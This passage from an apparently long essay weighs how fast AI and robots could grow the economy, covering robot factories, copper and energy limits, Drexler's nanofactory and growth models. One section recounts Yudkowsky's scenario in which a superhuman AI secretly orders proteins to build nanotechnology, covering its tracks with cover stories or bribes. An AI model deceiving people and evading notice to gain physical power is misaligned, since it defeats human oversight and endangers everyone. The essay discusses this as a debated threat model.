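On the other hand, AI might learn more from each robot it built than human engineers do, which would make the fast doublings come sooner. Davidson and Hadshar also cite animals as evidence that complex, mobile things can multiply quickly. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Engineers aren't necessarily limited to what evolution achieved. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, while an industrial economy has to mine and refine its raw materials. Davidson and Hadshar expect doublings in days or weeks to come mainly from their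 third phase, nanotechnology.

### Robots in 2026

The robot population is growing much more slowly than in any of these estimates. Davidson and Hadshar say its last doubling took six years, a growth rate of about 12% a year. They calculated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, most of them small models for research or greeting customers. Even if every one could work as well as Binder assumes, they would replace fewer than 400,000 people.

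Prices are already close to what the estimates require. Binder reported in August 2026 that the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labor day and night would pay for itself in six weeks.

Robots have made real advances but are still a long way from building and repairing a factory unaided. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". A year later, Binder reported that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, and that language models were operating robot arms and flying drones.

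Binder thinks the missing part is control. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. People with a simple two-pronged hook in place of a hand can farm and weld. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would understand space and movement well enough to run such machines. This is the least certain step in his argument. Robots need fast reactions and a sense of touch, for which little training data exists, and AI could become very good at research while remaining physically clumsy. In that case, the second stage might start many years after the first.

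Once robots work well, manufacturers could skip many of the early doublings in robot numbers by converting car factories, if they could get enough motors and chips. If each robot replaced four workers, replacing a billion workers would take 250 million robots, about 11 doublings from today's 100,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a billion humanoids a year would be only about ten times the number of cars now produced, and each would weigh about a tenth as much as a car.

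### Minerals and energy

As mining expands, it uses up the best ore first. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy ten times as large would mine ore with about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would require 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below about 0.1%, the copper is mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

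MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that multiplying the world's energy use by 100 with solar power would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times the known and estimated resources. They point out that the Earth's crust contains vastly more, but most of it is in rock that is very costly to process. Binder's proposal to use aluminium instead is a better answer. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium is the most common metal in the crust.

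Declining ore quality would hardly slow growth over the first few doublings. Mining accounts for about 1% of output, and Binder estimates that worse ores would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. But his estimates stop at an economy ten times as large as today's, which is just over three doublings. The acceleration to weekly doublings takes 17 doublings, and nobody has made a comparable estimate of how it would affect the supply of metals.

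Oil would run short sooner. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. At projected 2030 costs, Binder finds that an economy running entirely on solar panels and batteries would double in about 1.5 years, and one running on nuclear power in 1.4, compared with 0.9 for fossil fuels before depletion. This obstacle, too, would slow growth without preventing it. Solar power also sets a minimum doubling time, because panels cannot multiply faster than they generate the energy needed to make more.

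### Building time and missing skills

Slow construction holds back growth more in a fast-growing economy, because the materials tied up in it could have been producing more machines elsewhere. If builders committed the average dollar's worth of materials two years before a structure came into use, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.49, a doubling time of 1.4 years. Materials arrive gradually, so a two-year average delay corresponds to a project of about four years. Most factories take one or two years to build. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days by Binder's account and ten months by MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

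Recent American data show how quickly human builders can respond. According to FRED's *Private fixed investment*, a series from the national accounts, spending on new factory buildings almost tripled in three years, from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, before slipping to $219 billion in 2025. Part of the rise was inflation in building costs, but the pace still makes Binder's account, in which the transition takes several years, look reasonable.

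A scarce component could cause more trouble than slow builders. Input-output tables average over whole industries, so they would not show a shortage of one kind of machine tool or chip-making equipment. Binder does consider the case where machines cannot do a few jobs. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. That allows about four doublings, enough for a distinct second stage but far too few to reach weekly doublings. It also assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, some of which may take years of training.

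### Regulation and demand

Governments could forbid or delay this, for example by refusing building permits. Binder replies that any country that allowed automated factories would soon be vastly richer and better armed than its neighbours, so some government would always be tempted to allow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue that a single country that waived its permit rules would soon contain most of the world's industry.

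Their argument is strong once growth is well under way. A country that doubles its output every year produces four times as much after two years, and a rival that refused to follow would be in serious danger. The argument is weaker at the start, when the rewards are still uncertain and a willing country may depend on others for chips or machine tools. Governments that controlled those supplies could delay the second stage by refusing to sell them, at least until the willing country learned to make its own.

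Growth might also slow for lack of customers. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. The reply under the post compares the economy to a computer game in which a player builds ever larger automated factories without needing shoppers. Binder adds that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase takes only a little more than three doublings, and after that growth would continue only if the owners of the machines wanted something other than consumer goods, such as weapons, computing power or a lead over their rivals.

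## Nanotechnology as a separate or merged stage

Robot factories built with present technology might double in number about once a year, but some proposed forms of nanotechnology could double in hours. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar make nanotechnology the third phase of physical growth, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. They add that AI might develop it before any industrial explosion. The world would then largely skip the years of robots building robots, and fast physical growth would begin soon after advanced AI arrived.

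Nanotechnology here means *atomically precise manufacturing*, in which machines build objects by placing atoms or molecules where a design calls for them. The charity evaluator GiveWell explains in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) that most of what laboratories and companies call nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes, is something else.

### Drexler's nanofactory

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined tiny robots called *assemblers*. According to Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World*, these assemblers would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in position, and people could program them to build almost anything, including more assemblers. In his later technical book *Nanosystems*, Drexler analysed a desktop factory with the molecular machinery fixed in place inside it.

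*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that ordinary chemistry mixes ingredients and waits for molecules to collide at random. A nanofactory would instead use *mechanosynthesis*, pressing one molecule against another at a chosen spot so that they bond there.

Drexler calculated that each device could perform over a million such operations a second. A factory could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and production systems could double their own capital stock in the same time.

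These figures are consistent with one another. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that places a million atoms a second places 10 billion in 10,000 seconds, so making a kilogram in that time takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. For the factory to copy itself in the same time, each device and its share of the supporting machinery can contain at most 10 billion atoms, about a fifth of the mass of a gut bacterium.

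At that pace, a kilogram of machinery would grow to a billion tonnes in under five days, if it had enough power. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, so a billion tonnes of machinery that copied itself from the air every 2.8 hours would need about 160 times as much power as people now use. Building from an oil-like raw material would take less energy, but somebody would have to supply the material. Drexler's doubling time limits how fast the factories could copy themselves, and the economy as a whole would soon grow more slowly than that.

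Such speeds are conceivable because the machines are so small. Suppose a robot arm a metre long makes one movement a second. An arm ten million times shorter, with its tip moving at the same speed, makes ten million movements a second because each movement is ten million times shorter. Its load is tiny, but so is the arm, so it can handle its own weight in materials ten million times as quickly. Small machines also have more surface area per gram, which lets them take in material faster.

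Biology provides a partial check on the speed of Drexler's devices. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells and takes up to 200 steps a second. Drexler's devices would have to work about 5,000 times as fast.

### The argument over feasibility

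Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was the best-known critic of the idea. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need to control every atom near a reaction, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. In an exchange published by *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already guide reactions without them. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that water-based machinery could not make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler said his factories would need neither enzymes nor water.

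Ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow instructions, but they assemble only proteins, so they don't answer Smalley's question about harder materials. None of the people GiveWell interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled the matter.

Two official reviews did not settle the question either. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. GiveWell notes that the Society's criticism seems to concern the free-roaming assemblers Drexler described in 1986 more than his later factory design.

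Researchers have two possible routes. On the "hard" route, they move individual atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope, as IBM did to spell out its name. On the "soft" route, which Drexler prefers, they start with DNA or proteins that fold themselves into useful shapes. Drexler has suggested a molecular 3D printer that works in liquid and moves in steps of about a nanometre. Heat would shake it too much to place small molecules accurately, so engineers would use it to build stiffer machines, then use those to build better ones. The physicist Richard Jones doubts that soft machines can lead to hard ones this way.

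Forecasts of when this would happen have a poor record. In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers within 30 years, according to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022). Shariatmadari's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In 2015 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, told GiveWell that a version able to change society might be possible within a decade. They assumed heavy investment and agreement on a route, but neither followed.

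Chemists have made molecular motors and a "nanocar" that moves on them, and three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for work on molecular machines. But Contrary Research, which writes for investors, reports that these parts are still made piecemeal. It quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that the field was still "building tools that will enable us to build tools".

Protein design has advanced much further, largely because of AI. In 2020 the AlphaFold program began predicting the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to AlphaFold's developers, and half to David Baker for designing proteins unlike any in nature. Designers can now make proteins that bind to a chosen target, as well as some simple enzymes. A factory would need thousands of such parts working together, and Jones's doubt about the step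 to harder materials would still apply.

### What living things show

Organisms copy themselves much faster than any factory does, so they are the best evidence that physical growth could become very fast. The doubling times for bacteria, fruit flies and rats in the table come from *The Industrial Explosion*, and the one for algae comes from *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Main limit as a model for industry |
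|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | hours | no brain, and probably too simple to build complex machines |
| Algae | less than a day | no brain, and they need light and dissolved nutrients |
| Fruit flies | days | weak, with very limited intelligence |
| Rats | about six weeks | they make no tools and need ready-made food |

None of these organisms could rebuild an industrial economy, which contains machines for making other machines. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that artificial replicators might overcome this limit by multiplying first and building later. They could have something like an instinct to stop copying themselves in certain conditions, or an AI could send them new instructions.

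Living things also keep up these speeds only for short periods. A gram of algae that doubled every day would outweigh the Earth in 93 days. Real algae run out of light or nutrients long before that, or something eats them. Industrial replicators would similarly run short of power and raw materials.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider biology a lower limit on what engineers could achieve. Evolution can only make changes that help at each step, and it built life from proteins, which weak forces hold in shape. Those forces are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and perhaps hundreds of times weaker. Weak bonds made it easier for mutations to produce useful variations, but a designer who could plan ahead would not need the bonds to be weak.

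This is a good reason to think that better machines are possible, but it gives little idea of when anyone will build them. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the information in the world's books could fit into a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide. More than sixty years later, even after one of the most successful runs of engineering in history, a two-terabyte memory card held one fifty-seventh as much information in a larger space.

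### Yudkowsky's short route through the laboratory

Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman AI could develop nanotechnology far more quickly by starting with the molecular machinery already found in biology. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than people and can work out how proteins fold. It orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to make crude molecular machines, which then build better ones. He guessed that the laboratories would take about a week to deliver, which would give the AI about 19,000 years' worth of thinking in which it might find a quicker way.

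On Yudkowsky's account, advanced AI and nanotechnology arrive almost together. AlphaFold has since provided a partial test. It solved much of the folding problem without being anything like a general intelligence, and nanotechnology did not follow within a week. This shows that protein folding was only one of several hard problems, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining an AI that could also do everything else.

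The time needed to develop nanotechnology depends mostly on how many experiments must be done in sequence. If the work needs 200 rounds of three days each, it will take about 20 months, however fast the AI thinks. If better theory reduces that to ten rounds, it will take a month. Running many experiments at once helps only if the AI can plan them without waiting for earlier results. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* accepts that a superintelligence would have to do physical tests, but treats the delay as minor. Nobody knows how many rounds would be needed, and that number determines whether nanotechnology is a separate stage or a merged one.

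Hanson raised a related objection in December 2008, in the comments under his post *Whither Manufacturing?* He argued that if production depended on many distant suppliers, an AI would find it harder to build what it needed without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could invent cover stories or pay bribes, and that ribosomes were already general-purpose factories that could copy themselves. Hanson thought this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

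### Self-replication by degrees

Yudkowsky was much less confident that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly if people developed it without such an AI. His post *Total Nano Domination* (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) begins with reasons to worry. A factory that could make its own parts and solar cells would hardly need trading partners, so its owners could keep each improvement and build on it. He also cites nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas's calculation that some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, which might make a one-week lead seem decisive.

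He then gives reasons for doubt. The owners would still have to design weapons or some other means of control, which takes a great deal of engineering. Factories would also become able to copy themselves gradually, making a quarter of their own parts at first, then half, then 90%. By the time one country had a fully self-copying factory, its rivals would have factories nearly as good, and they would still have their old nuclear missiles.

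A short calculation supports most of this argument, but the last step to full self-copying is a weak point. If a factory makes a fraction f of its own parts by value and buys the rest, each dollar of bought parts supports 1/(1 − f) dollars' worth of new factories, or $2 when f is 50%, $10 at 90% and $100 at 99%. So factories would get cheaper for years before they could fully copy themselves. But going from 99% to 100% differs from the earlier steps because bought parts then stop limiting growth.

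Yudkowsky expected a smooth path mainly because he thought design would be difficult. He found *Nanosystems* suitably cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that faulty parts would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. Computers already execute every instruction exactly, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make them do what people want.

How suddenly machine minds would arrive also depends on whether nanotechnology comes first. Yudkowsky imagined a world that already had nanotechnology when it produced its first uploaded human brains. Running on molecular computers, the uploads might think 10,000 times faster than people, so a one-hour lead would equal more than a year of human research. If uploads came first and ran at a hundredth of human speed, the leading team would gain no special advantage. AI is becoming capable on ordinary chips well before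 anyone has molecular computers, so the jump Yudkowsky imagined now looks less likely.

### Can a factory do without the rest of the economy?

Hanson doubted that nanofactories would be self-sufficient. In *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he posted in reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that people who think about the future tend to imagine units as independent as a cell or a small tribe, but that modern producers are rich because they depend on one another. Drexler's factory would have to automate everything, including quality control, waste disposal and error recovery. Hanson thought this would take much better AI than existed at the time, and that full nanotechnology would therefore probably have to wait for machine minds.

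Yudkowsky replied that automation should be easier at the molecular scale, where parts behave very regularly and no people walk through the factory. He agreed that it would come gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing, with each human operator overseeing a larger and larger system.

In *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson added that even full automation would not necessarily bring production into the home. When a plant handles bulk materials, its output rises with its volume, but its cost rises roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the volume therefore costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Transport costs and the need for variety favour smaller plants, and he saw no general law about which effect would be stronger.

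The scale argument may be weaker for a nanofactory made of identical tiny devices, since doubling its output would mean doubling the number of devices. Hanson's own forecast of very fast growth also supports local production, since he wrote in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article that fast growth would probably discourage slow long-distance transport.

### Hall's two-part revolutions

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall expects information to speed up first and physical production to follow. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he calls each great acceleration a "ka-boom", in which the "ka" is a change in how people handle information and the "boom" is its physical result. The "ka" before industry was printing and science, and the one before farming was writing and its forerunners, such as cave pictures and tally marks. The latest is computers and the internet.

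Hall also uses the pattern to forecast the next growth rate. Like Hanson, he notes that scientific publishing was already growing at roughly the pace the industrial economy later reached. Computing has been doubling about once a year, so he expects the economy to do the same, growing by 70% to 100% a year after a transition of about a decade. A second calculation gives the same answer. Hanson's speed-up factor fell from about 250 for farming to 60 for industry. Another fourfold fall would make the next factor 15, which would shorten a 15-year doubling time to one year.

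Hall admits that this is a wild guess. The second calculation extends a trend through two points. The historical pattern is also loose. Proper writing appeared thousands of years after farming began, so the order holds only if cave pictures and tally marks are counted. The gap between information and production was about three centuries for printing and tens of thousands of years for cave pictures, a range too wide to give a useful estimate of the next gap.

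Hall's growth rate is still close to what Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robot factories from completely different data, so his "boom" would not need nanotechnology.

### Does Hanson's argument survive cheap labour?

Hanson's economic argument is that nanotechnology affects too little of the economy to cause a new era. He set out the arithmetic on a mailing list in July 2000. Manufacturing was about 17% of the American economy, and physical capital earned perhaps 20% of income, so the physical capital used in manufacturing earned about 3.5% of income. Making that capital free would be worth about as much as one year of ordinary growth. In the 2008 article, he made the same argument with a looser figure of less than 10% of American output.

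This argument is persuasive as long as people do most of the work. A nanofactory would make cheap goods, but shops, hospitals and building sites would still have to pay their staff. Hanson never claimed that it covered a world of cheap machine labour, and said in the same message that making labour cheaper in every industry would be "a huge deal".

If AI made labour free and other costs stayed the same, manufacturing capital's share of all costs would rise from 3.5% to about 12%. Collison's *Manufacturing Matters* similarly links the relative importance of manufacturing to AI replacing services. But even saving 12% of all costs would only be a one-off gain.

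The effect on the growth rate matters much more. As in the AK model, growth would then depend on how quickly capital can produce more capital, and nanotechnology would speed up that process.

How much nanotechnology would add to growth depends on how much new capital it could make. The table starts with an economy of machine workers that doubles every year. It assumes that nanotechnology makes part of the cost of new capital negligible and leaves the rest unchanged.

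| Share of the cost of new capital that becomes negligible | New doubling time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months |
| 90% | 5 weeks |
| 99% | 4 days |

In the first row, the change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary improvements in robots. Nanotechnology would cause a separate acceleration only if it replaced most buildings, mines and power stations as well as factory equipment. Drexler's version might do so, because it would build mainly from common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and would need far less copper and steel. But if ordinary mines and building sites still accounted for a tenth of the cost, the economy could not double faster than about once every five weeks, even if the nanofactories copied themselves every three hours.

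## When two accelerations look like two steps, one step or a ramp

Most products need both the thinking that AI would do and the physical work that robots would do. A better design for a house is worth little until somebody builds it. If the two kinds of work accelerate separately, gross world product might rise in two steps, in one step or as a ramp, depending on how easily one kind of work can replace the other and how much time separates the accelerations.

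### How the two kinds of work combine

Let C be the amount of cognitive work in the economy, whether people or AI do it, and let P be the amount of physical work. Both start at 1. If they matter equally at the start, the usual formula for output is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, 2/(1/C + 1/P). As C grows without limit, 1/C vanishes and output approaches 2P, which is twice the output when C equals P. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × P, so a 100-fold rise in cognitive work gives a 10-fold rise in output, and output has no ceiling.

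The table gives the level of output, starting from 1, when only cognitive work increases.

| Elasticity | 10 times the cognitive work | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 15 | no ceiling |

As in Hanson's growth-mode formula, the growth rate of output is an average of the growth rates of the two inputs, weighted by their shares of income. At an elasticity of 0.5, the weight on cognitive work starts at a half, falls to 9% when there is ten times as much cognitive as physical work, and falls to 1% at a hundred times. By then, even very fast progress in AI hardly affects total output, and growth speeds up again only when physical work does, which produces two steps.

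At an elasticity of 1, the weight on cognitive work stays at one half no matter how plentiful that work becomes. So if cognitive work doubled every six months, output would double about once a year without any new robots.

### Evidence on the elasticity

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), based mainly on studies of how easily businesses replace workers with equipment. One review of those studies found an average of 0.3, and newer studies find between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, businesses also give them tasks that people used to do, so equipment and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

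Computers provide a second kind of evidence. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article in which Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, but Jones and Tonetti report that it has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it. But those figures date from December 2024, before much of the spending on AI, and older computers could do only a narrow range of tasks.

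Other economists choose higher values. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes 1.2 between routine and cognitive work, on the grounds that an economy can shift towards products that need more of whichever type of work is cheaper. The 1.2 is a modelling choice, and routine work is not exactly physical work.

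Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work for anything like a 100-fold change. The evidence favours a value below 1 for the first few years, but it could rise later as people redesign products and change habits. For example, engineers can find designs that use less steel, and a good video call can replace a flight. If AI makes cognitive work much more plentiful and its share of income (wages plus payments for AI) falls, that would be a sign that the elasticity is below 1.

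### Models with many tasks

Economists have made this more precise by modeling the economy as many tasks that machines take over one at a time. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

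A simple version of the model shows how the speed of automation affects growth. Suppose machines do a share β of all tasks, and do them so cheaply that those tasks no longer limit anything. People crowd onto the rest. Output is then proportional to

(1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks raises output fourfold. Output doubles because the automated half no longer limits production, and doubles again because twice as many people work on each remaining task. The ceiling of 2 in the first table therefore becomes 4 if every displaced office worker moves into physical work and has the equipment to do it.

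If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is constant. At an elasticity of 0.3, taking over 1.7% of them a year gives growth of about 2.4%. For output to double every year, machines would have to take over about 38% a year. People have been automating tasks for centuries, but growth accelerates only if the pace of automation rises.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by only 18% (their formula gives 19%) if AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity. The calculation assumes that this work now earns a third of national income and that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and the stock of equipment doubled, the same formula would give about 2.4 times the original output. The 18% figure is a reasonable guide only to the first few years.

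They also simulate the future, including the feedback between automation and new ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives newer figures for the faster case, with growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

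Growth accelerates smoothly in both cases, but the model almost guarantees this by arranging all tasks in a single line from easiest to hardest for machines, with no break between thinking and physical work. The estimates behind it are also weak, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period. If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, the lower limit on machines' yearly advantage over workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

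Jones calls the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. But in the March version, machines gain on people by 9.5% a year, a doubling about every seven years. AI software has been improving much faster than that. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expecting automation to come sooner than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

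Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, focus more on what happens when the last bottlenecks disappear. Their illustration assumes that full automation would multiply world output by 100. If AI is 100 times as productive as people at each task and nobody changes jobs, automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by 63 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. When the elasticity is 0.5, automating those tasks multiplies output by only 9, and automating the last 10% then multiplies it by another 11. A low elasticity delays most of the growth without reducing the total.

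Erdil and Besiroglu find it hard to imagine full automation without explosive growth, which Davidson defines as more than 30% a year. They consider slow automation one of the better objections to expecting such growth. For slow automation to keep growth moderate, automating everything would have to take far more computing power and data than the amounts at which AI first speeds up the economy.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy in which investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Building capital quickly costs more than building it slowly, which spreads the acceleration out. Users choose the elasticity, the computing power needed for full automation and many other parameters, so GATE produces a range of scenarios rather than one forecast. Because it treats all labour tasks alike,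 with no separate category for manual work, it can show how steep a ramp might be but not whether physical automation would form a second step.

Korinek and colleagues do make the distinction, because the AI in their model affects only cognitive occupations. The model comes close to describing the first stage alone.

| Scenario for the United States in 2030 | Share of all labour tasks done with AI | GDP growth that year | GDP compared with no AI |
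|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and an economy growing at 15.4% would double in just under five years. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because the model has no robots, so they don't show whether growth would then fade or a second stage would begin.

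### When the steps merge

Two accelerations look like one if the second begins before the first has faded. At any elasticity below 1, the first step fades as cognitive work becomes so plentiful that more of it hardly helps. Suppose it is over when the weight on cognitive work has fallen from a half to a tenth. If cognitive work grows at a continuous rate g_C and physical work at g_P, the first step lasts

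ln 9 ÷ (((1 − σ)/σ) × (g_C − g_P)) years

Suppose cognitive work starts doubling every six months while physical work keeps doubling every 20 years. The first step then lasts about 8 months at an elasticity of 0.3, 1.6 years at 0.5 and 6.5 years at 0.8, and it never fades at 1 or above.

The next table uses an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive work starts doubling every six months at the beginning of year 1. Physical work starts doubling every year, either six months or ten years later. A yearly doubling is close to the estimates for robot factories.

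| Year | Output growth with a six-month gap | Output growth with a ten-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112% | 64% |
| 2 | 130% | 22% |
| 3 | 117% | 9% |
| 4 | 109% | 5% |
| 5 | 104% | 4% |
| 6 to 10 | 100–102% | about 3.5% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

With a six-month gap between the two accelerations, growth jumps from 3.5% to more than 100% within a year and stays there. Nobody could tell from the national accounts that there were two causes. With a ten-year gap, output roughly doubles in two years and then growth falls back almost to where it started. Many people would conclude that the AI boom had ended, and the second acceleration would surprise them.

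The ten-year case counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test and the six-month case does not. On these assumptions, the gap has to be at least about a year and a half, nearly the length of the first step, for the takeoff to count as slow.

A faster software explosion makes two steps easier to see. If cognitive work doubled every two months, the first step would last about six months, and robots would have to follow very quickly for the steps to merge. If it doubled every two years, the first step would last about seven years, which would leave plenty of time for robots to catch up.

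At an elasticity of 1, growth could still accelerate in two steps, but it would not fall between them. With the same doubling times, it would rise to about 100% a year when cognitive work took off and to about 180% when physical work followed. The first step would account for most of the transformation.

### What shortens or lengthens the gap

AI that is good at research could help engineers design robots and train the software that controls them. It could also direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold before any robots arrive. At an elasticity of 0.5, every doubling of physical work doubles total output once cognitive work is plentiful. If AI-directed workers achieved the full tenfold gain over five years, the added growth would fill most of the dip between the steps.

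The first stage also makes the second more profitable. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations are 34% higher in 2030 than they would be without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5% lower. A robot that can replace an electrician becomes more valuable as electricians become the scarce input. Investors would see this coming and might start building robot factories early. Because factories take a long time to build, the gap between the two stages could be short only if investors did start early.

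Physical experiments lengthen the gap between the two accelerations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Robotics is in between, because engineers can test control software in simulation but have to run a physical robot hand to learn how long it lasts.

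Law can add delays that better technology does not remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first COVID vaccine in the United States. A key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A month is trivial in an economy that doubles every 20 years, but an economy that doubles every year would double twice while a factory waited two years for a permit.

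The gap between the two accelerations could be very long if physical tasks need far more computing power than cognitive ones. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through such a case. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, but struggle with tasks people find easy, such as walking. In the paper's example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

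That 80-year gap follows from assuming that physical work needs about ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work, and that the world's AI computing power grows by only 22% a year. The computing power that companies use to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. If the world's AI computing power grew that fast, a ten-million-fold increase would take under 11 years. Growth at that rate may not last, but the comparison shows how much the length of the gap depends on the growth rate.

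### Broad automation and the ramp

Automated research is central to the two-step picture because it makes cognitive work grow explosively and then helps to automate physical work. Another view is that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, such as bookkeeping, driving and building, and that automated research matters less.

American history gives this view some support, because better machines have helped most when they took on more kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023. The loss is still 57% if the elasticity is 0.1.

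Korinek and colleagues find something similar for the near future. In their extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. In their model, research still needs physical tasks, and new ideas take years to accumulate. They warn that their estimate is probably too low because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and others include more of this feedback in their work and find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through enough tasks quickly enough.

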